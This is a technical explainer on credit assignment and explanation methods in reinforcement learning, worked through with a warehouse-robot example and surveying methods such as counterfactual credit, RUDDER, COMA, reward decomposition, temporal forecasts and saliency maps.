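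In chess, *transpositions* are different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A robot's routes can have them too. On an open grid, a robot has 924 shortest routes to a station six squares east and six squares north. All of them take 12 steps, so no single turn is necessary. The choice of route hardly affects deliveries, but it does affect estimates of credit, because training often stops exploring after it has found a few good routes and its estimates for the others remain poor. The estimated advantage of an action depends on the estimates for its alternatives, so it will be wrong too. If a supervisor asks why the robot turned north at the third square, the correct answer may be that east was just as good and chance during training decided the turn, in which case an explanation that claims north was better is wrong.

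In other tasks, actions rarely influence the outcome. Forklifts that cross at random may determine how long a trip takes, whatever the robot does. In a picking task, only one bin in a thousand may hold the right item, so almost every search ends with nothing. Pignatelli and colleagues measure an action's influence by how much the range of likely returns changes once the action is known. If that range hardly changes for any action, the robot has little to learn from.

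If a robot has never made a delivery after charging, there is no success to assign credit for. Pignatelli and colleagues count this as a failure of exploration rather than credit assignment. An engineer whose trained robot never charges should therefore first search the training logs for trips in which it charged and then delivered. If there are many, credit assignment or the discount factor is the more likely cause.

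### Four answers for one turn

The junction with two aisles shows how much the measures of credit can differ. Aisle A is clear on 70% of trips, and it returns 14 when clear and 4 otherwise. Aisle B always returns 12. On one trip, an untrained robot that picks either aisle with equal probability enters A and finds it clear.

| Measure | Credit for entering A | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 11 | Average return of A, with and without queues |
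| Advantage | −0.5 | 11 minus 11.5, the average over both aisles |
| Hindsight ratio | 2 for a six-step trip, 1 for a delivery | Probability of A given the outcome, divided by its probability beforehand |
| Counterfactual credit | +1 | 14 minus 13, the average over both aisles when A is clear |

The Q-value is a forecast, and most of the 11 comes from the delivery bonus, which the robot would also have earned in aisle B. If the designers raised the bonus from 20 to 1,020, both Q-values would rise by 1,000, but the choice of aisle would matter no more than before. A high Q-value therefore doesn't show that the action caused anything. Pignatelli and colleagues describe Q-values as measuring the correlation between actions and outcomes, which is easy to learn and enough for choosing actions.

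The advantage leaves out the return the robot could expect anyway. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) builds on the idea that the advantage is the causal effect of an action on the return, and splits each return into a part that the agent caused and a part outside its control. But the advantage is an average effect, so entering A has a slightly negative advantage even though it saved two steps on this trip.

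*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) measures how relevant an earlier action was to a known outcome. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) presents the formula with a hindsight ratio that weights each later reward by this relevance. The ratio is the probability of the action given the outcome, divided by its probability before the outcome was known. Suppose a robot turns onto route A half the time, both routes deliver the parcel equally reliably, and only A takes six steps. If the trip took six steps, the probability that the robot used A rises from 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is 2. If we know only that the parcel arrived, the probability stays at 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The turn therefore mattered for the length of the trip but not for the delivery, and a person might well explain it that way.

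Counterfactual credit holds the luck fixed and changes only the action. When A is clear, the average over both aisles is 13, so entering A gets a credit of +1. When A has a queue, the average is 8, so entering A gets 4 − 8 = −4. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the credits average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which is the advantage of entering A.

Credit assignment is difficult because it is hard to know what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. A robot that took aisle B can't tell whether aisle A was clear. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* addresses this without a model of the environment, by learning a summary of the later part of the trip that contains no information about the action itself. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that causal measures hold up better when the task changes but are much harder to learn from experience.

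Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, tested such measures on a small task with two branches. The first action chooses the branch. On one branch the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other a coin toss decides. Their method replays a recorded episode with some actions replaced, and divides the change in the return among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It was the only method that gave the first action more credit for a success through skill than for one through luck. They also report that only their method and the advantage gave no credit to the last action before the coin toss. With exact probabilities, the hindsight ratio for that action would be 1, which also means no relevance, so this second result probably depends on which version of each method they tested.

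Several of these measures compare an action with what the same policy usually does, which doesn't matter in training but is a weakness when explaining a finished policy. Once the robot has learned to take B every time, the advantage of B is 0 and its hindsight ratio is 1 for every outcome, as if the choice had no effect. To answer the supervisor, an engineer has to compare the two Q-values instead, and splitting them into parts that a user can follow is a separate task.

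### Tracing a habit back to its training

Training discards both the trips and the credit it assigned to actions in them, so the finished policy holds no record of which experience led to which behaviour. Engineers could solve this by keeping the logs if the missing record were the only problem. Recent work on *data attribution*, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, tests that idea.

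Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, trace the behaviour of PPO agents to single records in the latest batch. A record holds one state, action and reward, along with the advantage estimate. The influence of record i is

Iᵢ = Σ ∇f · ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the record pushes the network's weights, ∇f is the direction that would most increase the behaviour in question, and the sum runs over the training steps that used the record. Take a network with only two weights. If braking becomes more probable in the direction (2, −1) and a record pushes the weights by (0.3, 0.1), its influence is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The record made braking more likely.

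One study followed how an agent learned to slow down behind another vehicle on a simulated highway. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end, the influence scores were mostly noise, so an engineer who looked only at the last batch would learn almost nothing about why the car brakes.

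The method also helps find faults. In a small grid world, the records that harmed learning most had wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign, so a bad move counted as better than average. When the researchers filtered out harmful records in each round, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training.

Better training doesn't prove that the scores identify true causes, and Hu and colleagues concede that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Each experience changes the policy, which then collects different experiences. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) track a record's influence over several rounds. In a spacecraft-landing game, they found records that looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode, a bias towards recent events much like the one discounting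 creates.

Liu and colleagues then compared their scores with the effects of removing data and retraining, over two rounds, on two simulated walking robots. The rank correlation was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The older kind of score that Hu and colleagues had adapted reached 0.06 and 0.14. A filter built on the new scores still reduced the experience needed to match ordinary training by an average of 43%. Scores with such weak correlations can help clean up training data, but a supervisor could not rely on them to identify which trip taught the robot its habit.

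Even a complete log may not show which earlier experience mattered. Suppose a robot runs into a queue on its first trip through aisle A, so it tries aisle B and learns that B is better. To measure the effect of the first trip, an engineer deletes it and replays the rest of the log. The robot still learns to prefer B because the trips through B are still in the log, so the first trip seems to have had no effect. But without that trip, the robot might never have tried B. Rege (2026) proved in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that replay cannot in general recover the true effect of an experience, and that the effect it estimates can even have the opposite sign.

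Rege also found conditions in which the problem shrinks or disappears. With a small enough learning rate, replay comes close to the true effect. If the learner affects later data only through its actions, and its action probabilities are known, the statistics of ordinary training are enough to calculate the effect. But those statistics cover every way training could have gone after the experience, and a warehouse will usually have the log of only one run.

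Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit in a small language model, responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Only outputs from the first 200 of 1,000 training steps earned a bonus for the habit, so its cause was known. Standard attribution methods picked out those outputs more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the training steps by the size of their adjustments, with no information about the habit, did about as well. A method limited to recent data, as in Hu and colleagues, found none of the outputs because they came too early in training. Robot controllers differ from language models in many ways, but they may also pick up a habit early and keep it.

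### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Another approach moves a delayed reward, during training, to the earlier steps that contributed to it. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018) does this with a network that processes an episode step by step and predicts the final return after each step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes that step's reward.

Suppose the prediction is 10 when a trip starts, because half of all trips end in a delivery with a reward of 20. It rises to 18 when the robot charges, falls to 12 when a door jams, rises to 17 when the robot finds another route, and reaches 20 on delivery. The rewards are then 10 for the start, followed by +8, −6, +5 and +3, which add up to the original 20. The robot receives the +8 as soon as it charges, instead of 500 steps later.

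Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving rewards within an episode leaves the best policies unchanged if the total reward stays the same and there is no discounting. Their method, RUDDER, learned much faster than standard methods in artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also raised PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in those where rewards came late.

That proof holds for any division of the reward, even an arbitrary one. *Episodic return decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that gives every step an equal share. In a 500-step delivery, each step would get 0.04, so the swerve would get as much as the stop at the charger. The best policy would still be the best, but the equal shares would not explain which steps mattered.

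RUDDER's redistributed rewards are more informative, but they mix skill with luck. The robot gets a reward of −6 when the door jams, even though it didn't jam the door. The rewards can also miss a cause. If the battery gauge reads "full" late in the trip, the network may predict the delivery from the gauge without using the earlier stop at the charger. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem.

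### A language model that names the causes

RUDDER has to learn from experience which events matter. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model that already has general knowledge about how events are connected. In their *Explanatory World Models*, the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a record of what happened and names the earlier events that explain each outcome. The software then moves the reward to those events:

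1. The language model lists the likely causes of each outcome and gives each cause a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The software takes the reward away from the event that earned it.
3. It drops causes below a minimum weight and divides the reward among the others in proportion to their weights.
4. If a cause has causes of its own, the software passes its share further back in the same way, up to a set number of stages.

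Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 20, and the language model gives "picked up the parcel" a weight of 0.9, "charged the battery" 0.6 and "turned left at the last rack" 0.05. With a minimum weight of 0.1, the left turn is dropped. The remaining weights add up to 1.5, so picking up the parcel gets 20 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 12 and charging gets 8. In a second stage, the software looks up the causes of picking up the parcel and divides the 12 among them. If the causes are "scanned the shelf label" and "charged the battery", with equal weights, each gets 6. Charging then has 14 and scanning has 6, which still add up to 20.

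Corcoll and colleagues tested the method on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They withheld the rewards for those achievements until the end of each episode, then gave them as one sum. Ordinary PPO hardly did better than random play. LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model, learned about as well as the new one when episodes lasted at most 150 steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the new method scored about twice as much as LaRe.

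In WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, only the new method solved the harder tasks. It performed almost as well as a version that used the game's true recipes instead of the language model's explanations, which suggests that the explanations were mostly right, or at least right enough for this game.

Credit can be useful even when it is incomplete. In three Crafter episodes that Corcoll and colleagues examined, the player earned 4.00 in total, and wood received the largest share, between about 1.6 and 1.8. Placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, both necessary steps, received credit only at the second stage. The training runs on Crafter used just one stage, which would have given those two steps no credit in the three episodes, but the player still got much better at the game.

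The method also depends on names the language model can interpret. In a film recommendation task, it did better with real titles than with anonymous ones. On a video dataset with mostly anonymous identifiers, it did worse than training on the full step-by-step rewards. A warehouse log full of entries such as "bin 1047, state 3" might cause the same problem. None of the experiments involved a robot.

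The list of causes is useful to someone who wants an explanation because it accurately records where the reward went, which ordinary training doesn't do. The experiments don't establish whether those events caused the delivery, because they compare scores rather than removing each cause and replaying the episode. Even a correct list would explain the delivery, not the robot's next decision. For example, a robot that earned 14 for charging may have learned to stop wherever it sees a yellow sign like the one above the charger. The language model never examines the network, so its explanations could be plausible and useful for training without matching what the policy responds to.

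A wrong explanation can also distort training. The proof for RUDDER assumes no discounting, but the training algorithm may still discount the rewards after the software has moved them. If the language model mistakenly credits an early left turn, the robot gets part of its reward of 20 sooner, and therefore less discounted, whenever it makes that turn. The robot could then learn to make the turn regularly, in which case the explanation would have caused the behaviour it was meant to explain.

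### One reward for several robots

In a fleet, training also has to work out which robot earned the reward. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cooperative set-up, in which all agents share one reward that depends on everyone's actions, and each agent acts on its own partial view. One of the paper's test environments is RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which robots fetch requested shelves. The reward is sparse, coming only when a requested shelf reaches the delivery point.

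Suppose each robot in a team of three receives a reward of 1 for a delivery. The first carries the shelf, the second backs out of an aisle to let the first through, and the third drives in circles in an empty corner. Because their rewards are equal, this episode encourages circling as much as carrying. Over many episodes the error averages out, but every additional robot adds noise.

A *difference reward* asks what the team would have earned without one robot's contribution:

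Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Robot i's difference reward is G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is what that reward would have been if robot i had done something neutral, such as wait. Without the carrier there would be no delivery, so its difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If the second robot had stayed in the aisle, it would have blocked the carrier, so it also gets 1. The circling robot gets 1 − 1 = 0. The credits add up to 2 although the team earned only 1, because the delivery needed both the carrier and the second robot.

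Difference rewards can also come out too low. If two robots head for the same shelf and either could deliver it, removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0. A manager who concluded that both were useless and withdrew them would lose the delivery.

To calculate G₋ᵢ, engineers have to run the simulation again for each robot or know the reward function well enough to work it out. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a learned estimate instead. During training, a central network called the *critic* sees the whole warehouse and estimates the Q-value of all the robots' actions together. The credit for robot i is

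Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. It keeps the other robots' actions a₋ᵢ fixed and averages the critic's estimates over every action robot i could have taken, weighted by robot i's own policy. Suppose the second robot backs out with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2, and the critic estimates 0.9 for backing out and 0.1 for staying. The baseline is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Backing out gets a credit of 0.9 − 0.74 = +0.16, and staying would have received −0.64. For the circling robot, the estimate is 0.9 whatever it does, so its baseline is also 0.9 and its credit is 0.

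Better credit assignment doesn't give a robot information about where the others are. Kontogiannis and colleagues train each robot to infer, from its own observations, the useful part of what the others see. Their method outperformed earlier ones on RWARE. The second robot might then back out because it has inferred that a carrier is coming. An explanation would have to include that inference, which may be wrong.

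COMA needs the critic only for training, but a warehouse that kept it could use it to distinguish a robot that is clearing the way from one that is driving in circles. The two may look equally idle to a worker on the floor. The critic's estimates would have to be accurate for the current traffic. The same formula also gives a robot no credit for clearing the way once its policy does so every time, so the engineer would again have to compare two estimates directly, 0.9 for backing out and 0.1 for staying.

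## Explaining an action by the future the agent expects

Credit assignment traces an outcome back to its causes. A supervisor who sees the robot turn into aisle B may instead want to know what reward the robot expects there. The two Q-values forecast this, but each is a single number. Several methods split that number by type of reward, by time or by probability.

### One forecast for each kind of reward

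Suppose the engineers label every reward in the warehouse as delivery, travel or waiting, and the software learns a separate Q-value for each label.

| Reward type | Aisle A | Aisle B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Travel | −6 | −8 | −2 |
| Waiting | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | +1 |

The −3 comes from the 30% risk of a 10-step wait. The answer to "why B rather than A?" is now that B loses 3 less to waiting and 2 more to travel. The delivery bonus cancels out.

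Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed this kind of explanation. If c stands for a reward type, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

and the last column of the table lists the Δ values. Researchers had split rewards before, but in order to speed up learning, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) recounts. That paper draws the separate Q-values as a set of "reward bars" for each action.

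The split also shows why the robot switches to aisle A when the designers lower the discount factor to 0.8. If the queue is at the end of the aisle, A is ahead by about 0.60 on delivery and 0.47 on travel, and behind by 0.35 on waiting. The delivery bonus, which made no difference without discounting, is now the largest reason for the choice because A usually delivers sooner.

A real reward can have many more types, and a long row of bars is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore cut the list down to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the fewest disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary. Suppose an action is ahead by 3 on waiting, 2 on collision risk and 0.5 on battery wear, and behind by 4 on travel and 0.3 on noise. Waiting alone doesn't outweigh the total disadvantage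 of 4.3, but waiting and collision risk together come to 5. Without collision risk only 3 would be left, which is less than the disadvantage on travel alone, so the explanation can leave out battery wear and noise.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The separate Q-values are correct only if they are all based on the same future behaviour. HRA, an older method, calculates each reward type's forecast as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid world with gold bars worth 10 each, cliffs with a penalty of 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ended the episode. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then ran into a wall until the episode timed out. Its treasure forecast was based on taking the treasure, and its gold forecast was based on going back for gold. Moving up to the treasure would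 have ended the episode and forfeited the gold, so hitting the wall always scored higher.

Their own algorithm first finds the one next action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value, and then moves every type's estimate towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

They proved that, with a table of states, this leads to an optimal policy and to the correct Q-value for each type. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, although in the grid world a simple network's estimates came very close to the exact values.

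*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) nevertheless used HRA, after checking that it learned to drive on a simulated highway about as well as an agent with an undivided reward. This check does little to show that the explanations are accurate, because an HRA agent can score well while its separate forecasts describe something other than the policy it follows.

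Accurate forecasts can reveal problems in a reward. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the penalty for crashing hardly affected the agent's decisions, even close to the ground. Nearly all the difference between actions came from *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards that designers add to make learning easier, in this case for low speed and nearness to the landing pad. The agent still landed safely, so its score would not have revealed the problem. In the HRA agent, they found large positive forecasts for penalties, which can only be zero or negative, and traced the error to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

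A robot's actions may be places in a camera image. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot with one network for each part of the reward. Each network takes in the colour and depth image and assigns a Q-value to every pixel, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest total Q-value. If one part rewarded the right colour and another the right shape, a supervisor could see which one led the gripper to the wrong object.

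### When each reward will arrive

Reward types leave out time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down, past four coins worth 1 each, or up, to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Their method, *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, produces a list instead:

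Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The lists add up to the same Q-values, but they also show that the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

The network receives the same observation as before. For each action it outputs N + 1 numbers, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything after that. In training, the target for the first number is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later number comes from the list for the best action in the next state, discounted and shifted by one place, because a reward four steps away now will be three steps away after the next step. Training only the sum of the list failed to produce the right list, unsurprisingly, since many different lists have the same sum.

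Without discounting, the warehouse robot's list for aisle B has seven entries of −1 and then +19 at step 8, when the parcel arrives. The list for aisle A has five entries of −1, then +13 at step 6, nine entries of −0.3 and +5.7 at step 16. The peak at step 6 corresponds to the clear trip, and the peak at step 16 to the trip with a queue. Because the delivery bonus is always 20, the supervisor can also work out the chances from the list. The bonus contributes 14 at step 6, which means a 70% chance of delivery then, and 6 at step 16, which means 30%. If the size of the bonus varied, a contribution of 6 could equally come from a small bonus that was certain. The list also doesn't show that the two deliveries are alternatives, since a robot that sometimes made both could have the same entries.

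Towers and colleagues added the method to agents that had already learned Atari games. The retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals on all three games tested, for example 399 against 387 on Breakout. Retraining took about 7 hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary training. The lists explain the retrained agent rather than the original. The two agents' Q-values were close, but the agents may still choose differently when two actions have nearly equal values.

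In Space Invaders, the forecasts showed a reward every 8 or 9 steps, in line with how often the agent could shoot. The first two peaks were sharp and later ones spread over several steps, so the agent's forecast was less certain about rewards further in the future. In a submarine game, subtracting the forecast for waiting from the forecast for firing gave one positive and one negative spike, and almost nothing afterwards, because waiting only delayed the reward. A supervisor who asked why the agent fired could learn that choosing between firing and waiting made little difference.

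For long tasks, one entry can cover several steps. Six entries of five steps each cover as many steps as thirty single-step entries, but they no longer show at which step within an entry a reward is expected.

### What will happen, and how likely it is

A supervisor may care more about events than about rewards. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states it is expected to lead to and 10 that use expected rewards. For a grid-world agent that answered questions about alternative routes, van der Waa and colleagues simulated the most probable course of events on each route. At the junction, this method would mislead the supervisor. The most probable trip through aisle A is clear and returns 14, so the robot's choice of B would look like a mistake.

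Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, take all possible trips into account. Their method estimates the *expected future outcome* of an action after h steps:

O_h(s, a) = E[o_h | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π]

Here o can be any quantity of interest. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of that event at step h.

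To explain a choice, the software also needs forecasts for actions that the policy rejects, but the policy rarely takes those actions on its own trips. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore record a partly random driver and learn expected totals over one step, then two, and so on. The target for h steps is what happened in the first step plus the estimate for h − 1 steps from the next state, assuming the driver follows the policy from there. Each recorded step is enough for one update, even if the random driver did something else afterwards. Subtracting the total for h − 1 steps from the total for h steps gives the expected outcome at step h. In aisle A, the expected number of deliveries is 0.7 within 15 steps and 1 within 16, so the probability of a delivery at step 16 is 0.3.

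Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to collect and drop off a passenger without running out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at around step 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger only from step 18 onwards. The forecasts thus revealed the fuel level at which the policy changed its plan. The 10-unit forecast also showed that the taxi could run out of fuel if it met too much traffic, and they suggest that a designer could use this to reconsider the penalty for failure.

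In another state, the policy chose to drive south rather than east. The forecast for driving south was an early drop-off, at about step 7, with a roughly 0.5 chance of running out of fuel. The forecast for driving east was a detour to the petrol station. Comparing the two explains the choice, because the risk of running out was similar either way and the eastern route took longer. With only the forecast for south, the choice might seem reckless.

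The taxi's policy took 500,000 steps to train. The settings for the explanations specify 5 million steps, and the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of six events. The simulation was small enough for them to calculate exact probabilities, which they compared with the predictions. The average squared errors were below 0.001, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But for actions that the policy had not chosen, the largest errors averaged 0.44 for the probability of a drop-off and 0.78 for that of a move, compared with 0.12 and 0.28 for chosen actions. These errors matter because a contrastive explanation depends on the rejected action.

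### Videos of earlier episodes

An engineer can also show what happened when the agent was in a similar situation before. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) stored 60,000 observations from trained agents, along with the agents' actions. To explain a new observation, the software summarizes the activity inside the agent's network as a few numbers and finds the stored observation with the closest numbers. It then plays the 50 steps that followed. The user sees two such five-second clips from different moments, because the same situation can develop in more than one way.

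This requires no labels, retraining or value function. But if the robot entered aisle A, two clips would both show a clear aisle about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the supervisor would not learn about the queue. The clips also can't show the foil, because a trained robot that always takes aisle B produces no recordings of aisle A.

In a survey of 26 university students, Towers compared three kinds of video with two kinds of saliency map, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence the agent. The students preferred the videos in 83.3% of direct comparisons. One kind that did well grouped the agent's behaviour into "skills", so people evidently liked it even though the skills the software found were rather poor. Two examples of the same skill had an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match, while examples of different skills scored 0.64. Towers concedes that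 the survey measured preference rather than understanding. In a later test on Ms. Pac-Man, described in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that people identified an agent's goal 53% of the time from clips of similar episodes and 35% of the time from summaries of reward forecasts, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Chains of cause and effect

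A forecast that B saves 3 in waiting doesn't explain how turning into B reduces the wait. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the steps in between with a causal diagram. For an agent that plays the war game StarCraft II, an expert draws arrows between nine quantities, such as the number of supply depots, the size of the army and the number of enemy buildings destroyed. Each arrow is associated with an action. During training, the software uses the agent's recorded experience to learn equations for the strength of each link.

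To answer "why build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. It reports only the beginning and end of the chain, so that a long chain doesn't overwhelm the user. To answer "why not build barracks?", it works out the conditions in which barracks would be the better choice and reports how they differ from the current ones. In the researchers' example, the agent has one supply depot, and according to the equations, it should switch to building barracks when it has three. The software therefore explains that the agent is building a supply depot to have more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

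As a check, they used simple versions of the equations to predict each agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method could not handle well. The lower accuracy matters for robotics, where many actions are continuous.

The researchers then divided 120 people into four groups, which watched the StarCraft agent with different explanations or none. Afterwards the participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

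| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little from watching. People given the causal chain did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given the list of variables (p = 0.034), but people given the more detailed version did not. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

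The better predictions suggest that the chains were useful, but the expert's diagram describes the game, not the agent's network. A different network that built a supply depot in the same situation could receive much the same explanation, whatever had triggered its choice. The method also depends on someone drawing the diagram correctly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the arrows from data and can handle infinitely many actions. An engineer still has to specify which separate quantities make up the environment, which is difficult if the robot has only camera images.

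### When the forecast is wrong

All these explanations can be wrong about the future, but the meaning of an error depends on where the forecast comes from. In reward decomposition, the agent chooses its action by adding up the forecasts. If the robot avoids aisle A because it overestimates the queues, the forecast of −3 for waiting is wrong but still explains why the robot turned. An engineer who compares it with the warehouse's records can find the mistake and correct it. In Ruggeri and colleagues' method, the predictors are separate from the policy. If they overestimate the queues, the policy may not share the error, in which case the engineer would be looking for a fault in the robot that exists only in the explanation.

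Even forecasts the agent uses may contain errors that do not affect its choice. If the network's estimate for aisle B is 2 too high on travel and 2 too low on delivery, the total is still 12. The robot behaves correctly, but the supervisor reads that the longer aisle requires no more travel than the shorter one. Ruggeri and colleagues propose adding a margin of uncertainty to each forecast but leave this for future work.

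### Policies that act without a forecast

Many training methods, including COMA and PPO, use a critic only during training, while a separate policy network chooses the actions. If the critic's estimates are higher for aisle B but the policy network sends the robot into aisle A, breaking down those estimates won't explain why the robot turned into A.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows how to split the critic's estimates by reward type in a broad class of actor-critic methods. This helps designers find out why learning fails, because the critic guides the policy's training. It is less useful for explaining a particular action of the finished policy.

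A second reply is to forecast what the policy will do without examining how it decides. Ruggeri and colleagues' predictors work for any policy. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) runs the agent forward twice, once as usual and once with the user's alternative, and uses separate predictors to compare how strongly each kind of reward influences the two routes. The explanation leaves out influences that are similar on both routes.

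*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs the policy in a simulator and splits the rewards by type and by time, with no retraining. A language model selects the method based on the user's question, and it chose correctly in 96.7% of cases. Users can also ask what would have happened if the controller had been more cautious. In the test system, which pumps water between four tanks, the software answers this by making each change in the pumps' voltage smaller. If the policy would raise the voltage from 5 to 9 volts, a cautious version might raise it only to 7. These methods require a simulator that matches the real system, and the jittering feet of the four-legged robot showed how a simulator can mislead.

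These replies give the consequences of an action, which may not be its cause. If the robot entered aisle B because of the yellow tape on the floor, a perfect forecast would still show that B saves 3 in waiting. With reward decomposition, an engineer can test whether the forecast was the reason by leaving out the waiting forecasts and adding up the rest. Aisle A then totals 14 and B totals 12, so the robot would take A, which means that waiting did decide the choice. An engineer can't run this test on a policy network, because it doesn't choose actions by adding up forecasts.

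### Who chooses the labels

Reward decomposition can explain an action only in terms of the reward types that someone has defined, and those may mean little to the people reading the explanation. A warehouse supervisor, for example, may understand "waiting" but probably not "velocity shaping reward". The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) criticises the method for being hard to interpret and for lacking evaluation with end users. Juozapaitis and colleagues aimed their case studies at experts.

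Kim and colleagues use a language model to divide the reward's program code into meaningful parts, so engineers don't have to do this before training. In the junction example, however, the code contains only −1 for each step and +20 for a delivery. Dividing this code gives "steps" and "delivery", and the explanation becomes that B takes 8 steps on average and A takes 9. The explanation leaves out the queue because the reward doesn't distinguish waiting from driving.

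An engineer using Ruggeri and colleagues' method could define "standing in a queue" as an event, even after training and without changing the policy, but only if they had already thought of queues. Temporal Reward Decomposition needs no labels. Its list for aisle A would show a second delivery peak at step 16, ten steps after the first, and the engineer could then investigate what sometimes delays the robot.

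## Reading the policy's inputs and internal representations

An engineer can learn what a policy responds to by changing its inputs and watching the action, or by examining the numbers the network computes between input and action. Either method could reveal that a robot turns into aisle B because of yellow tape on the floor, which a forecast of waiting times can't show. Changing the inputs is easier because it doesn't require knowing how the network is built.

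### Blurring one patch at a time

To make a saliency map by perturbation, the software blurs a small patch of the picture, runs the policy on the blurred picture, and records how much the output changes. It then restores the patch and moves on to the next one. Patches that changed the output a lot when blurred appear bright on the map.

Greydanus and colleagues introduced a widely used version for Atari games in 2018. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give its formula as

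S(f) = ½ |π(s) − π(s′)|²

where s is the original picture, s′ is the picture with a blur centred on point f, and π is the list of action probabilities. Suppose a robot at the junction enters aisle B with probability 0.7 and aisle A with probability 0.3. With the tape blurred, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the tape scores ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. Blurring a patch of bare wall changes each probability by 0.01, for a score of 0.0001. The tape would be the brightest thing on the map.

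Because the formula squares the differences, the map doesn't show whether the tape raised or lowered the probability of aisle B. Greydanus and colleagues drew a second map from changes in the value estimate. It shows which parts of the input affect the estimated return, and it may look quite different from the first.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two other kinds of maps. Gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Attention methods build a component into the network that weights the parts of the picture, then display those weights.

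### Narrowing the map to one action

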